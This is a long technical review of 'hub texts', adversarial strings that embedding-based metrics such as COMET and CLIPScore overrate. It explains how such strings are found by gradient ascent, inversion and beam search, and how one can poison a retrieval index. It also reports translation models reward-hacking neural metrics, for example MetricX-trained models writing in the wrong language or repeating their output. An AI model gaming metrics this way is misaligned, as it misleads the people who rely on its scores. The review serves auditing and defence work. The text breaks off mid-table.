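The hub embedding loses much of its score when it is inverted into text. The average score falls from 91.1 to 61.3 for Japanese and from 97.1 to 46.6 for German. The German vector scored higher than the Japanese one but produced a lower-scoring sentence, so a vector's score is a poor predictor of the score of its inverted text.

Part of the loss may be unavoidable because, as Deguchi notes, the hub embedding may not belong to any text. The search over vectors has no term that keeps v near the embeddings of real sentences, so only the starting point and the small steps limit how far v drifts from them.

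The inverter, trained only on real sentences, may also miss good texts that do exist. The *vec2text* repository has a demonstration with the encoder GTR-base that averages the embeddings of two sentences, one about Jack Morris, a PhD student at Cornell Tech, and the other the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. Given this average, which did not come from encoding a sentence, the inverter returns a garbled blend that begins "Morris was in the age of physics, the age of astronomy".

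With 20 rounds of correction and a beam of four, the output is more orderly, giving the sentence about Morris almost word for word and then phrases from the novel. This fits how GTR-base works. It averages its token vectors, so two texts placed end to end have an embedding roughly between those of the separate texts, apart from the effect that each text has on the other's tokens. When the mixture contains only 10% or 20% of the novel's embedding, the output is the original sentence about Morris. A small shift away from a real sentence's embedding therefore does little harm, but a large one can produce a text unlike either sentence.

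By the same reasoning, the text closest to the average of COMET's 2,074 reference embeddings might be very long and contain something from every reference. An inverter trained on single sentences would not produce such a text. The hub embedding is even harder to invert, because 10,000 steps of optimisation have moved it away from that average.

Even an image, which gradient ascent can adjust gradually, falls somewhat short of the best vector. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) attacked ImageBind, a model that embeds text, images and sound in one space. The centre of the embeddings of all text queries had an average cosine of 0.454 with the individual queries. An image optimised to match the centre reached 0.392. The attack was still effective because real images averaged only 0.311 with their own captions.

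Some of COMET's loss was avoidable, because the later local search found texts that score much higher than the inverter's best sample. It recovered 17.8 of the 29.8 points (60%) for Japanese and 21.2 of the 50.5 points (42%) for German. The remaining gaps of 12.0 and 29.3 points could mean that no text scores higher or that the search got stuck. The recovered points also don't prove that the inverter missed a text close to the hub embedding, because the final text's embedding may be in a different part of the space and still score well.

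### How high is a score of 79?

COMET scores are hard to interpret without comparisons, because bad translations don't score near 0. *Remedy-R* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) tested COMET-22, the 2022 version, on deliberately faulty outputs, such as empty translations, copies of the source, translations into the wrong language and unrelated sentences. Average scores ranged from 45 to 70, depending on the type of fault. The German hub text's 67.8 falls within this range, as does M2M100's 66.0. The Japanese hub text's 79.1 is clearly above it, although the test sentences and languages were not the same.

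The scores from the contest offer a closer comparison for Japanese, because Morioka and colleagues used almost the same WMT'24 test set:

| Output for English–Japanese | COMET |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o translations | 87.3 |
| Short GPT-4o translations with the last eight words repeated | 79.1 |
| Hub text after local search | 79.1 |
| mBART translations | 73.4 |
| M2M100 translations | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o translations with a note about a professional translator | 61.8 |
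| Sentence from the inverter | 61.3 |
| Copy of the English source | 52.4 |

The hub text scores as highly as a usable translation that repeats its ending, and higher than the output of two translation models. A strong translator still scores eight points higher than the hub text. COMET would therefore rank a system that always outputs the hub text below the best one available, but above some that actually translate.

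The sentence from the inverter is a much weaker attack, scoring about ten points below M2M100 for Japanese and 19 below it for German. It is the only text in the study that is both fluent and the same for every input. Deguchi and colleagues describe its score as already inappropriately high. The score is high for an unrelated sentence, compared with 52.4 for a copy of the source, but it is within the range that Tan and colleagues found for other faults. The evidence that a single text can outscore a working translator comes entirely from the unreadable texts.

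The study's comparison with a public leaderboard also favors the hub text. The Japanese hub text's score of 83.1 would have placed it above three systems submitted to WMT'23, but the local search used WMT'23 and its references to choose every token, and the submitted systems had no access to those references. The small drop relative to M2M100 on WMT'24 makes it plausible that the hub text would also beat some submissions on new data, but a fair ranking would have to compare it with the systems submitted in 2024.

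### What the inverter contributed

The last step, local search, may not need the first two, because it can begin with any text. The paper reports no run that starts from an arbitrary sentence, so it does not measure how much the inverter contributes to the final score.

Starting the search from the inverter's best sentence may help, because that sentence scores 61.3 and a better start may lead to a better result. The final hub text also seems to keep some of the sentence's structure. The inverter's Japanese sentence and the hub text both contain an indirect question and end in a past-tense form, although the words are different. Since the search changes one token at a time, it may keep a structure that no single replacement can improve.

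On the other hand, the search tests 250,000 texts at each position, while the inverter produces 1,024 samples in total. The search gained 17.8 points for Japanese, and two or three good replacements might be enough to make up for a poor start. Part of the inverter's score may also come from picking the best of many samples. Scoring 1,024 random Japanese sentences on the tuning set and keeping the best might give a similar result without any inversion.

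Ten searches from ordinary sentences of the same length would test both alternatives. At the reported speed, they would take roughly 17 hours on eight GPUs if each needed 140 replacements. They would show the average result and how much it varies with the starting text. If the searches ended near 79, an auditor could skip the hub embedding and the inverter, and would no longer need white-box access to find the text. If they ended well below 79, training the inverter would have been worthwhile.

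The hub embedding is useful to an auditor even if inversion adds little. The auditor can find it without searching over text, and its score gives a rough idea of how high the metric can rate a translation that has nothing to do with the input. For COMET, that score is above the 87.3 of GPT-4o's translations. The true maximum may be higher, because gradient ascent may stop at a local optimum, and a high score for the embedding does not show that any text can reach it.

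### Scope and detection

A text with a chrF of 2.7 is easy to notice if anyone calculates chrF. Reviewers raised this point when rejecting the paper twice in 2025. One objected that when a metric compares two texts, matching their characters can filter out hub texts to some extent, so the problem may not be very serious. Deguchi calls this comment quite damaging and says the early drafts did not make clear enough which problem the work addressed.

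In their later paper on captions, Deguchi and colleagues concede that string matching and other checks can partly solve the problem for metrics like COMET. In their earlier paper on COMET, they recommend such checks or using several metrics at once. They argue that hub texts should be taken seriously because people sometimes rely on COMET alone to choose between systems and to filter training data.

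The experiment applies directly to the first of these uses. Anyone who ranks systems only by their average COMET score would place a system that always outputs the Japanese hub text above M2M100. The experiment applies less directly to filtering, because someone cleaning a collection of translated sentence pairs normally has no separate reference for each pair and so uses a metric that needs none. Deguchi and colleagues attacked a version of COMET that requires a reference. They present COMET as a case study of embedding-based metrics, and their steps could be adapted to a reference-free metric, but the Japanese and German results do not show how well that would work.

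The paper also addresses whether it was responsible to publish the hub text. A policy of the Association for Computational Linguistics may require researchers who find a vulnerability to coordinate its disclosure with those affected. Deguchi and colleagues reply that they had already shown the text on 14 March 2025, six weeks before the policy took effect. They add that users could enter such a text by accident, so the problem could arise without their method.

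Automated optimisation is a more realistic source of overrated translations than a person typing a mixture of Czech, Chinese and Japanese fragments by accident. Deguchi warns that developers also use embedding-based scores as rewards when they train models. Training a translation model to maximise COMET is a search for high-scoring texts, and the model could drift towards overrated ones without anyone intending an attack. The COMET study didn't train a model in this way, so it shows that such texts exist but not that training would find them.

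For their next target, the group chose a task in which the reviewers' remedy was not available: scoring image captions.

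## Searching for a caption that CLIP overrates

Deguchi considers hub texts a more serious problem in image captioning than in translation, because chrF can't compare a caption with an image. Deguchi and colleagues published their study of caption scores at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

Their ten main encoders all share CLIP's design. Three come from OpenAI, three were trained on the LAION image collection, three are Apple's DFN models, and the last is AltCLIP, which has a different text encoder. In a name such as ViT-B/32, the letter gives the size of the image network (B, L, H and g, in increasing order) and the number gives the width in pixels of the patches it divides each image into.

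As in the attack on COMET, the search finds the best vector, turns it into text and then improves the text token by token.

### A formula for the best vector

For COMET, finding the hub embedding took 10,000 steps of gradient ascent. With cosine similarity, a short calculation is enough. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the embeddings of n images, each scaled to length 1. The average cosine between a vector v and these images is

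J(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ (v · vᵢ) / ‖v‖ = (v / ‖v‖) · v̄, where v̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ

The vector v̄ is the mean of the normalised image embeddings. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, with equality only when they point the same way. Since v/‖v‖ has length 1, J(v) is at most ‖v̄‖. It reaches this maximum when v points in the direction of v̄, so the mean is the best hub embedding.

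If two images have the perpendicular embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), a vector equal to one of them has a cosine of 1 with that image and 0 with the other, for an average of 0.5. The mean of the two embeddings, (0.5, 0.5), has a cosine of about 0.71 with each image, so its average is also 0.71, which is higher.

The highest possible average, ‖v̄‖, depends only on the images. Its square equals the average cosine over all pairs of images, including each image paired with itself. In the example, that average cosine is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5, so the highest possible average is √0.5 ≈ 0.71. The closer together an encoder places its image embeddings, the higher a single vector can score on average. An auditor can compute this limit from a folder of images before searching for any text.

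The formula also simplifies the search for text. Since J(v) = ‖v̄‖ · cos(v, v̄), a text's average score is its cosine with the hub embedding multiplied by a constant. The text closest to the hub embedding therefore always has the highest average score, whereas with COMET a text further away could score higher than a closer one.

Deguchi and colleagues derive the best vector for two other common measures as well:

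- For the inner product, which doesn't divide by the vectors' lengths, the average score is v · v̄, with v̄ now the mean of the unscaled image embeddings. The best direction is again that of the mean, but doubling v doubles the score, so the score has no upper limit unless something restricts the length of v.
- For squared Euclidean distance, the quantity to maximise is −‖v‖² + 2v · v̄, plus a constant. Its gradient, −2v + 2v̄, is zero at v = v̄, so the length matters too. In the example, (0.5, 0.5) has a squared distance of 0.5 from each image, while the vector of length 1 in the same direction has 0.59.

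CLIPScore counts negative cosines as 0, so a vector could in principle score higher than the mean by moving closer to some images and letting its cosines with the others go negative. There are far too many ways of choosing those images to check them all. Deguchi and colleagues' mean vector had a positive cosine with every tuning image, which makes it the best among vectors with that property. Comparing every pair of image embeddings could show whether it is the best overall. If no pair has a negative cosine, leaving images out of the sum can only shorten it, so no other vector beats the mean.

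Black-box access that returns embeddings is enough for the whole search, whereas the attack on COMET needed gradients from its scoring network.

### From the vector to a text

Deguchi and colleagues used the 5,000 validation images of MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs, as the tuning set. For each encoder, they trained an inverter with 20 passes over MSCOCO's training captions. They then sampled 4,096 texts from the hub embedding and kept the one with the highest average score on the tuning images. To keep the samples varied but plausible, they used epsilon sampling, which rules out tokens below a fixed probability (here 0.02) and draws from the rest. Sampling took less than a minute on one GPU.

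The inverter has seen only embeddings of captions, but the hub embedding is an average of images. The next stage, beam local search, makes up for some of the resulting loss. It keeps up to k texts at a time:

1. For each text in the beam, choose at random a position not yet tried.
2. Put every token of the vocabulary in that position and compute each new text's average score.
3. Pool the new texts with the current beam and keep the k best.
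4. If the beam has changed, mark every position as untried. Stop once every position in every text has been tried without changing the beam.

The greedy search used against COMET keeps only one text, so in the earlier two-token example it got stuck at AA and never reached the better text BB. With a beam of two, the search can keep the lower-scoring BA alongside AA, and then change BA's second token to get BB.

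Deguchi and colleagues tried beam sizes from 1 to 100 with ViT-B/32. The score rose up to a beam size of 20 and was lower at 50 and 100, though still higher than at 1. The random order of positions may account for some of the drop. Since the computation grows in proportion to beam size, they tested only 5, 10 and 20 for each encoder and kept the best result on the tuning set.

For ViT-B/32, the search made 382 replacements in a text of 23 tokens and took 12,486 seconds (about three and a half hours) on eight GPUs. Deguchi and colleagues give a running time that also grows with the number of tuning images, but by the formula for J(v), one dot product with the mean can replace 5,000 separate cosines as long as none of them is negative. Most of the remaining computation is running the text encoder on about 49,000 candidates for each text in the beam.

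Early in the search, the best text still looked like a damaged caption. It began "a color photo" and mentioned the 2010s, a kingfish and a backpack. The final text began "today color photo" and continued with fragments such as "dishstaged", "croc" and "garethapproached", mixed with punctuation and a star symbol.

As in the COMET study, the search can't add or remove tokens, so the hub text has as many tokens as the inverter's sample. The hub text for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 is much shorter ("photo taken using dnskarchivesdgs unparalleled"), and it beats human captions by one of the smallest margins. A longer starting text might have done better, but Deguchi and colleagues did not test this.

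### Scores against human captions

Deguchi and colleagues compared each hub text with human captions on 5,000 MSCOCO test images and on 4,500 images from nocaps, a collection chosen to include objects that MSCOCO's captions don't cover. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which the hub text outscored the human caption.

| Encoder | MSCOCO: human | MSCOCO: hub text | Win rate | nocaps: human | nocaps: hub text | Win rate |
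|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 0.759 | 0.842 | 78.6 | 0.758 | 0.814 | 71.1 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 0.639 | 0.649 | 54.7 | 0.623 | 0.622 | 49.5 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 0.654 | 0.701 | 67.7 | 0.631 | 0.663 | 62.6 |
| LAION ViT-L/14 | 0.748 | 0.782 | 60.1 | 0.740 | 0.729 | 44.3 |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 0.771 | 0.825 | 65.9 | 0.759 | 0.716 | 35.4 |
| LAION ViT-g/14 | 0.721 | 0.747 | 58.2 | 0.714 | 0.680 | 38.4 |
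| DFN2B ViT-L/14 | 0.722 | 0.814 | 76.6 | 0.712 | 0.737 | 56.8 |
| DFN5B ViT-H/14 | 0.838 | 0.974 | 83.9 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 51.1 |
| DFN5B ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | 0.837 | 1.023 | 90.0 | 0.841 | 0.814 | 41.1 |
| AltCLIP | 0.635 | 0.643 | 52.1 | 0.623 | 0.628 | 51.8 |

On MSCOCO, the hub text has a higher average score than the human captions for all ten encoders. It also scores higher in more than half of the individual comparisons, so a few terrible human captions can't explain the result. On nocaps, it has the higher average for five of the ten encoders.

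The leads vary widely. AltCLIP's lead on MSCOCO is only 0.008. Even that is probably not due to chance if scores for other encoders vary about as much as those for ViT-B/32, which have a standard deviation of 0.08. But such a small lead means only that AltCLIP rates the hub text about as highly as a real caption. The 378-pixel DFN5B model gives the hub text a much larger lead, 0.186, despite its strong record of agreeing with human ratings, so good agreement on ordinary captions doesn't prevent a model from overrating a hub text.

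In individual examples, the hub text outscored the human caption despite having little to do with the picture. For a picture of skateboarders passing a bus, ViT-B/32 scored the human caption 0.793 and the hub text 1.012. The scores were 0.780 and 0.981 for a cat beside a laptop keyboard, and 0.806 and 1.034 for a small kitchen.

The hub text also outscored BLIP-2 on MSCOCO with all ten encoders, even though BLIP-2 writes a separate caption for each image. Ranking captioning systems by average CLIPScore alone would therefore put a program that always prints the hub text above BLIP-2.

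A hub text's score can depend heavily on the images used to find it. The score of the 378-pixel DFN5B model's hub text fell from 1.023 on MSCOCO to 0.814 on nocaps, while the human captions stayed at about 0.84. The hub text for ViT-B/32 lost only 0.028. Each search targets the mean of one collection of images, and other collections have different means. An auditor who wants a text that scores highly on many kinds of images should include several kinds in the tuning set.

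Beam search contributed much of this success. With greedy search, the hub text beat human captions for six encoders on MSCOCO and for none on nocaps. Beam search gave a better hub text in every case except LAION's ViT-g/14 on MSCOCO, where the greedy text scored 0.767 and the beam search text scored 0.747.

The metric's set-up could change these scores. Hessel and colleagues recommend putting "A photo depicts" in front of every caption, because it slightly improved agreement with human ratings. Deguchi and colleagues' formula embeds the text without a prefix. An auditor who uses the recommended prefix should search with it too, since the highest-scoring text may then be different.

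Deguchi and colleagues also attacked SigLIP 2, a newer encoder trained with a different loss. On MSCOCO, its hub text averaged 0.406 and human captions averaged 0.381. On nocaps, the averages were 0.400 and 0.380. The weakness evidently extends beyond models trained with CLIP's loss.

### A hub text in a search index

Encoders like CLIP also power search. In image-to-text retrieval, the query is an image and the system ranks a stock of texts by their cosine with it. Deguchi and colleagues added a single copy of the hub text to the captions being searched. Precision at rank 1 is the percentage of images for which the top result is a correct caption:

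| Encoder | MSCOCO: before | MSCOCO: after | Flickr30k: before | Flickr30k: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 50.5 | 44.2 | 78.0 | 70.0 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 57.0 | 52.4 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| LAION ViT-g/14 | 64.7 | 59.7 | 91.4 | 88.6 |
| DFN5B ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | 70.4 | 41.1 | 92.2 | 63.4 |
| AltCLIP | 57.9 | 50.4 | 85.5 | 69.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 69.4 | 54.2 | – | – |

In the worst case, inserting one hub text cut precision from 70.4 to 41.1, so it took first place from a correct caption for at least 29.3% of the images. It may have come first for many more, because precision doesn't change when the hub text replaces a wrong caption.

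This drop is much smaller than the same encoder's 90% win rate. To take first place from a correct caption, the hub text must beat all of the image's captions (usually five), not just one.

As a control, Deguchi and colleagues inserted a random caption from the training data instead of the hub text. With ViT-B/32 on MSCOCO, precision stayed at 50.5, so the damage comes from the hub text itself rather than from having one more text to search. They report this control for only one encoder.

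They also inserted 1,000 copies of the hub text, to imitate spam that repeats the same content. Precision at rank 1 was almost the same as with one copy (44.1 instead of 44.2 for ViT-B/32), since one copy is enough to take first place. But recall at rank 1,000, the percentage of correct captions that appear in the first 1,000 results, fell from 99.0 to 52.2 for ViT-B/32 and from 99.7 to 24.2 for the 378-pixel DFN5B model. With 1,000 copies of a random caption instead, ViT-B/32's recall was still 98.6.

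The copies all have the same embedding, so they take up 1,000 consecutive ranks. A correct caption therefore stays in the first 1,000 only if it outscores the hub text, and recall at rank 1,000 is the share of correct captions that do. The DFN5B model's recall of 24.2 means that one hub text outscores about three quarters of correct captions.

The test does not show that an attacker can find 1,000 different hub texts. A search engine that deletes exact duplicates would leave the attacker with only one copy. Small variations on one hub text might get past such a filter and still score well, but Deguchi and colleagues did not test any.

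The retrieval figures are hard to reconcile with the win rates. For ViT-B/32, a recall of 52.2 means the hub text outscored about 48% of correct captions, yet its win rate on MSCOCO was 78.6%. For the 378-pixel DFN5B model, the two figures are 76% and 90%, while for AltCLIP they nearly agree, at 51% and 52%. The two tests may prepare the texts differently or select different captions, but the study does not explain the gap. An auditor should check the discrepancy before quoting the higher win rates.

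### The gap between image and text embeddings

Deguchi and colleagues reduced the embeddings to three dimensions and plotted them. Images and captions formed separate clusters. During the local search, the hub text left the caption cluster and moved towards the centre of the image cluster.

The second part of that observation must be true, because the average score is proportional to the cosine with the image mean, and a text can only raise its score by turning towards that mean. The plot also shows that the text leaves the region of ordinary captions on the way. This led Deguchi and colleagues to suspect a link with the modality gap, the separation between a model's image and text embeddings.

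*Mind the Gap* (2022) documented this separation and traced part of it to the cone effect, in which neural networks tend to place all their outputs in one narrow region of the space. An image encoder and a text encoder therefore start training in different regions. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the vector between the two clusters' means and explains why training doesn't close it.

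CLIP's training requires each caption to be closer to its own image than to other images, but not to be close in absolute terms. Suppose two images are at (0, 1) and (3, 1) and their captions are at (0, 0) and (3, 0). Each caption is 1 unit from its own image and 3.2 units from the other. The loss is already small, although the images are on one line and the captions on another. Chowers and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training first removes the spread within each group in the direction of the gap between them. The forces that pull matching pairs together and push others apart then cancel in that direction, so the groups stay separated.

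A toy example shows how the gap could help a hub text. Suppose every image embedding has a component of 0.8 in a direction common to all images and 0.6 in a direction of its own. An ordinary caption has 0 in the common direction, 0.5 in its image's own direction and the rest in a direction shared by texts. Its cosine with its image is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, a typical value for a good caption. A text with 0.45 in the images' common direction and 0 in any image's own direction has a cosine of 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36 with every image, which is higher than the ordinary caption's.

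If we close the gap by giving the caption 0.8 in the common direction too, while keeping 0.5 in its image's own direction, its cosine with its image becomes 0.64 + 0.30 = 0.94. The best possible hub embedding still reaches only 0.8, because that limit depends on the images alone. In this example, the gap makes real captions easier to beat by lowering their scores, not by raising the hub's.

The most direct evidence comes from the reverse attack, in which one image matches many texts. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, made an image that outscored 99.9% of the real photographs in 25 categories. When they moved the two clusters closer together, halving the distance between their means, the same image outscored only 3.2%. But a new image made for the shifted model still outscored 63.2%. The gap therefore seems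 to matter, though narrowing it did not stop the attack.

Closing the gap completely can create hubs of a different kind. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, studied CLIP as a classifier, which labels an image with the class name whose embedding is closest. Let g be the image mean minus the text mean. Their correction subtracts αg from every image embedding x and adds αg to every class embedding t, so the means coincide at α = 0.5. Before the vectors are rescaled, the new score is

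(x − αg) · (t + αg) = x · t + α x · g − α g · t − α²‖g‖²

For a given image, the second and fourth terms are the same for all classes. The third term, −α g · t, differs between classes but not between images, so it gives some classes a bonus on every image.

Across ten data sets, accuracy improved with a mild correction and then fell as the correction grew. At α = 0.5, the classes with the largest bonus tended to receive the most predictions. In the least accurate setting on each data set, five classes received on average 67% of the predictions that changed from right to wrong. When Sato and colleagues subtracted the bonus, predictions became less concentrated on every data set, and accuracy partly recovered on most of them.

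These results are evidence against the simple rule that a smaller gap means fewer hubs, but they don't refute Deguchi and colleagues' suggestion. Sato and colleagues count how often class names from a fixed set are chosen. They don't search for new texts or make any claim about retrieval, where they think reducing the gap may well help. Their hubs also appear after the gap is closed, while the hub texts exploit models with the gap intact.

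Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *TowerBridge*, found that hubness in retrieval can fall while the gap stays almost the same size. They looked for directions in which the two encoders agree more on wrong matches than on correct ones, and shrank those directions by about 10%. Hubness fell in all 21 CLIP models they tested. When a caption retrieved the wrong image, that image was a hub in 28% of cases before the change and 19% after (medians across models). The gap grew by a median of 0.1% in the 18 models where they measured it.

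The direction of the gap still matters. In 24 models, the two directions that most favoured wrong matches lined up with the mean common to all embeddings and with the gap. In every model, shrinking these two directions by 10% improved retrieval, but removing them made it worse. Chowers and colleagues instead moved one cluster towards the other without deleting any direction, which made many models' outputs more stable under small disturbances with no loss of accuracy. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap has no single effect or remedy across tasks.

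A more drastic remedy, based on the formula for the hub embedding, is to subtract the image mean from every image embedding. The new mean would be zero, so no single vector would have an advantage, at least until the vectors are rescaled to length 1. Alomari and colleagues centred both clusters in this way for a different purpose. This lowered the sum of six recall percentages by 20.2 points on average, or more than three points each, which is a considerable loss for a search engine.

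The words in the hub texts suggest another cause. The hub texts for all three OpenAI models contain "photo" or "photographer", which Deguchi and colleagues attribute to how often such words appear in CLIP's training data. In an earlier Japanese version of the paper, Deguchi also gives the hub text for LAION's ViT-g/14, which contains "beforecamera" instead.

A simpler explanation is that "photo" is true of every photograph and so raises the score a little for each image. The word may also be left over from the inverter, which learned from captions of photographs. But the search could have replaced it with any other token, so when it finished, no single substitute scored better in that position. Scoring the caption "a color photo" on the same images would show how much of the hub text's score comes from an accurate but uninformative description.

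None of these studies has searched for a hub text in a model with a reduced gap. A direct test of the link would be to repeat the beam search on such a model and compare the new hub text with human captions scored by the same model. If the human captions gained more than the hub text, as in the toy example, the gap would be a large part of the cause. If the hub text kept its lead, the crowding of the image embeddings would more likely be the cause.

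## Other ways to find texts that a metric or retriever overrates

The attacks on COMET and CLIP start from a vector, so they work only if the metric embeds each text separately. Other searches change the text directly or change the system that writes it, and several need only the metric's scores.

### Training a translator on the metric

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, tested six metrics by training translation systems to score well on them. They first trained translators on human translations in the usual way, then fine-tuned them with minimum risk training. For each source sentence x, the translator generates 12 candidates ŷ, and the metric compares each with the reference y. Training then raises the expected score:

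Σ P(ŷ | x) · score(ŷ, y), summed over the candidates

If two candidates score 0.6 and 0.9 and have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the expected score is 0.66. Changing the probabilities to 0.5 each raises it to 0.75. The method uses only the metric's scores, so it doesn't need access to the metric's weights or embeddings.

The clearest failure came with BLEURT, a neural metric trained on human ratings, in English-to-German translation. BLEURT's score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. The translator translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences as the same German hotel review, and another 386 as a copy that differs in one capital letter. The review praises the hotel's location and helpful staff, and is readable apart from one garbled word. Its BLEURT score is 0.87 when the reference is "123" and 0.90 when the reference is the letter "a".

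The translator's training data contained many hotel reviews, which probably explains the subject. Minimum risk training can only reward texts that the translator already generates, so it favours overrated texts that resemble common training sentences. Another metric, BARTScore, relies on the probabilities a language model gives to texts. With BARTScore, the translator's most frequent outputs were long repetitions of "Mallorca!".

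Training on COMET caused no such collapse. For English to German, COMET rose by 13% and BLEU fell by 15%. This is weak evidence that COMET is safe, since a later version has a hub text. A translation model is unlikely to generate a text as garbled as that hub text. The COMET run also reached its best score after 550 steps, compared with 5,750 for BLEURT.

Combining BLEURT with a second metric stopped the repetition, even when the second metric was COMET. Yan and colleagues measured the variety of the outputs by their entropy, which was 6.58 bits with BLEURT alone and 11.55 with either combination. The maximum for 3,003 sentences is log₂ 3,003 ≈ 11.55, so almost every output was different.

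### Reward hacking without a reference

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, trained language models to translate into languages for which few human translations exist. They therefore used MetricX, a neural metric that can score a translation from the source alone. For each sentence, the model wrote eight translations, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the eight. These are the results for one model, LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, with spBLEU (a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words) for translation out of seven test languages:

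| Reward | Wrong language (%) | Average length (tokens) | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.67 | 83.0 | 15.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43 | 40.0 | 1.47 |
| MetricX and a language check | 3.96 | 79.1 | 12.38 |
| MetricX, language check and word check | 4.44 | 65.2 | 18.11 |

With MetricX as the only reward, the model nearly always wrote in the wrong language. MetricX receives the source and the translation but not the target language. When the task was to translate an English sentence into Chinese, a Korean translation scored −2.36 on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (best).

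Liu and colleagues found that a much smaller model learned to write every translation twice, which they did not see in the larger models. MetricX can also use a reference, which follows the translation in its input, so the second copy took the reference's place and matched the translation exactly.

The language check gives any output in the wrong language the lowest possible score. This got the model to write in the right language, but it still added material (human references averaged only 62 tokens). The word check rewards translations whose words correspond to words in the source, which penalises both additions and omissions. Adding the word check improved the translations and raised spBLEU by almost six points, but the score from the neural metric xCOMET fell slightly, from 70.84 to 70.25.

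When translating from Azerbaijani to Portuguese, people preferred the fully trained model's output in 42% of cases and the original model's in 24%. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. MetricX was therefore a useful reward once the two checks had blocked the easiest ways to exploit it.

### Choosing among ordinary translations

A metric can become unreliable even if nobody trains on it. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, a system generates several translations of a sentence, uses a metric to score each one against the others as if they were references, and outputs the one with the highest average score. When developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it, the evaluation is distorted. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*.

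For English to Chinese, they generated 20 candidates per sentence with a translation model of 7 billion weights. The baseline always takes the most probable next token:

| Translation chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (baseline) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

Each neural metric favours the translations it selected. According to Pombal and colleagues, a gain of more than one COMET point would normally mean that people prefer the new system over 90% of the time, but the gain is harder to interpret here. A comparison with human scores on another test set showed the same distortion, which suggests that chrF is not lower just because the chosen translations use different words from the reference. In the 2024 evaluation campaign, automatic metrics ranked a system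 that used COMET to select translations first for all 11 language pairs, but human judges did not.

Evaluating with a different neural metric only partly solves the problem. Choosing translations by their COMET scores also raised their xCOMET and MetricX scores, because these metrics have designs and training data similar to COMET's. Pombal and colleagues tried to correct COMET by predicting its score from several other metrics, using translations that no metric had selected. Among the strongest systems, the correction raised agreement with human rankings only from 0.678 to 0.685.

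Filtering training data with a metric caused less trouble than minimum Bayes risk decoding. Small models were trained on 80,000 sentence pairs selected from 10 million by a metric's scores. Models again scored higher on the metric used to select their training data, but with one of the three filters, scores on every other metric improved too, including chrF, which rose from 24.4 to 26.6. Much of that gain is probably real. A filter affects the output only through what the model learns, while minimum Bayes risk decoding uses the metric's scores to choose each output.

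### Evolving a translation

A pool of 20 ordinary translations is unlikely to contain a very strange one. Jon and Bojar (2023), in *Breeding Machine Translations*, searched much further with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters candidates and favours the best. They began with 40 English translations of a Czech sentence and copied each one 50 times, for a population of 2,000. One generation has three steps:

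1. For each candidate, draw two others at random and keep the best of the three.
2. Pair up the survivors and, in 10% of pairs, swap everything after a random position.
3. Replace about one word per text with a random word from an English word list. Occasionally insert or delete one.

With 300 generations, the algorithm computes up to 600,000 scores per sentence. The slowest combination of metrics took five days on one graphics card for 150 sentences, or 48 minutes per sentence. Unlike the local search used on COMET and CLIP, the algorithm can change a text's length, and it can temporarily keep a change that lowers the score and combine it with another change.

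Jon and Bojar counted a result as adversarial if the optimised metric rose and UniTE, a neural metric not used in the search, fell:

| Optimised metric | Sentences whose score rose (of 150) | Of these, UniTE fell |
|---|---|---|
| COMET with reference | 128 | 57 |
| COMET without reference | 148 | 142 |
| BLEU | 150 | 113 |

The table counts changes as small as 0.001, so it includes trivial cases. The averages show the same difference between the two versions of COMET. Optimising the reference-free version lowered average UniTE from 0.30 to −0.33. Optimising the reference-based version raised it to 0.47, because that score gives the search information about the reference, which also helps it find better translations.

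The reference-free version gave higher scores to text with rare words, invented names and missing punctuation. The search changed "Model was killed by chef" to "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier", which raised the score from 0.28 to 0.64. The reference-based version gave high scores despite wrong names and occasional double punctuation. In a sentence about a cycling trip in Moravia, the search changed the location to "Christiania", and the score rose from 0.83 to 0.95.

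These errors are easier to learn from than a hub text, because most of the translation remains and an auditor can see which change the metric missed. But each sentence needs its own search. The same algorithm would search for a hub text if it used the average score over a tuning set, though Jon and Bojar did not try this.

### Using gradients to choose words

Random changes waste most of their attempts. With white-box access, gradients can indicate which words to try. Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, make this possible by temporarily allowing mixtures of tokens. Each position has a number z for every token w, and the share of w in the mixture is

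exp(z_w / τ) / Σ exp(z_v / τ), summed over all tokens v

If the only tokens are "cat" with z = 2 and "car" with z = 1, then at τ = 1 the mixture is 73% "cat" and 27% "car". At τ = 0.1, it is almost entirely "cat". The model receives the average of the token vectors, weighted by the mixture, so gradient ascent can adjust z in small steps. A beam search then replaces the mixtures with real tokens, and the two stages alternate until the score stops improving.

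The goal is a semantic collision, a text that a model judges similar to a given input although it means something else. Song and colleagues also made fluent collisions by adding a language model's probability for the text to the objective. These are the percentages of successful attacks:

| Task | Success means | Unrestricted text | Fluent text |
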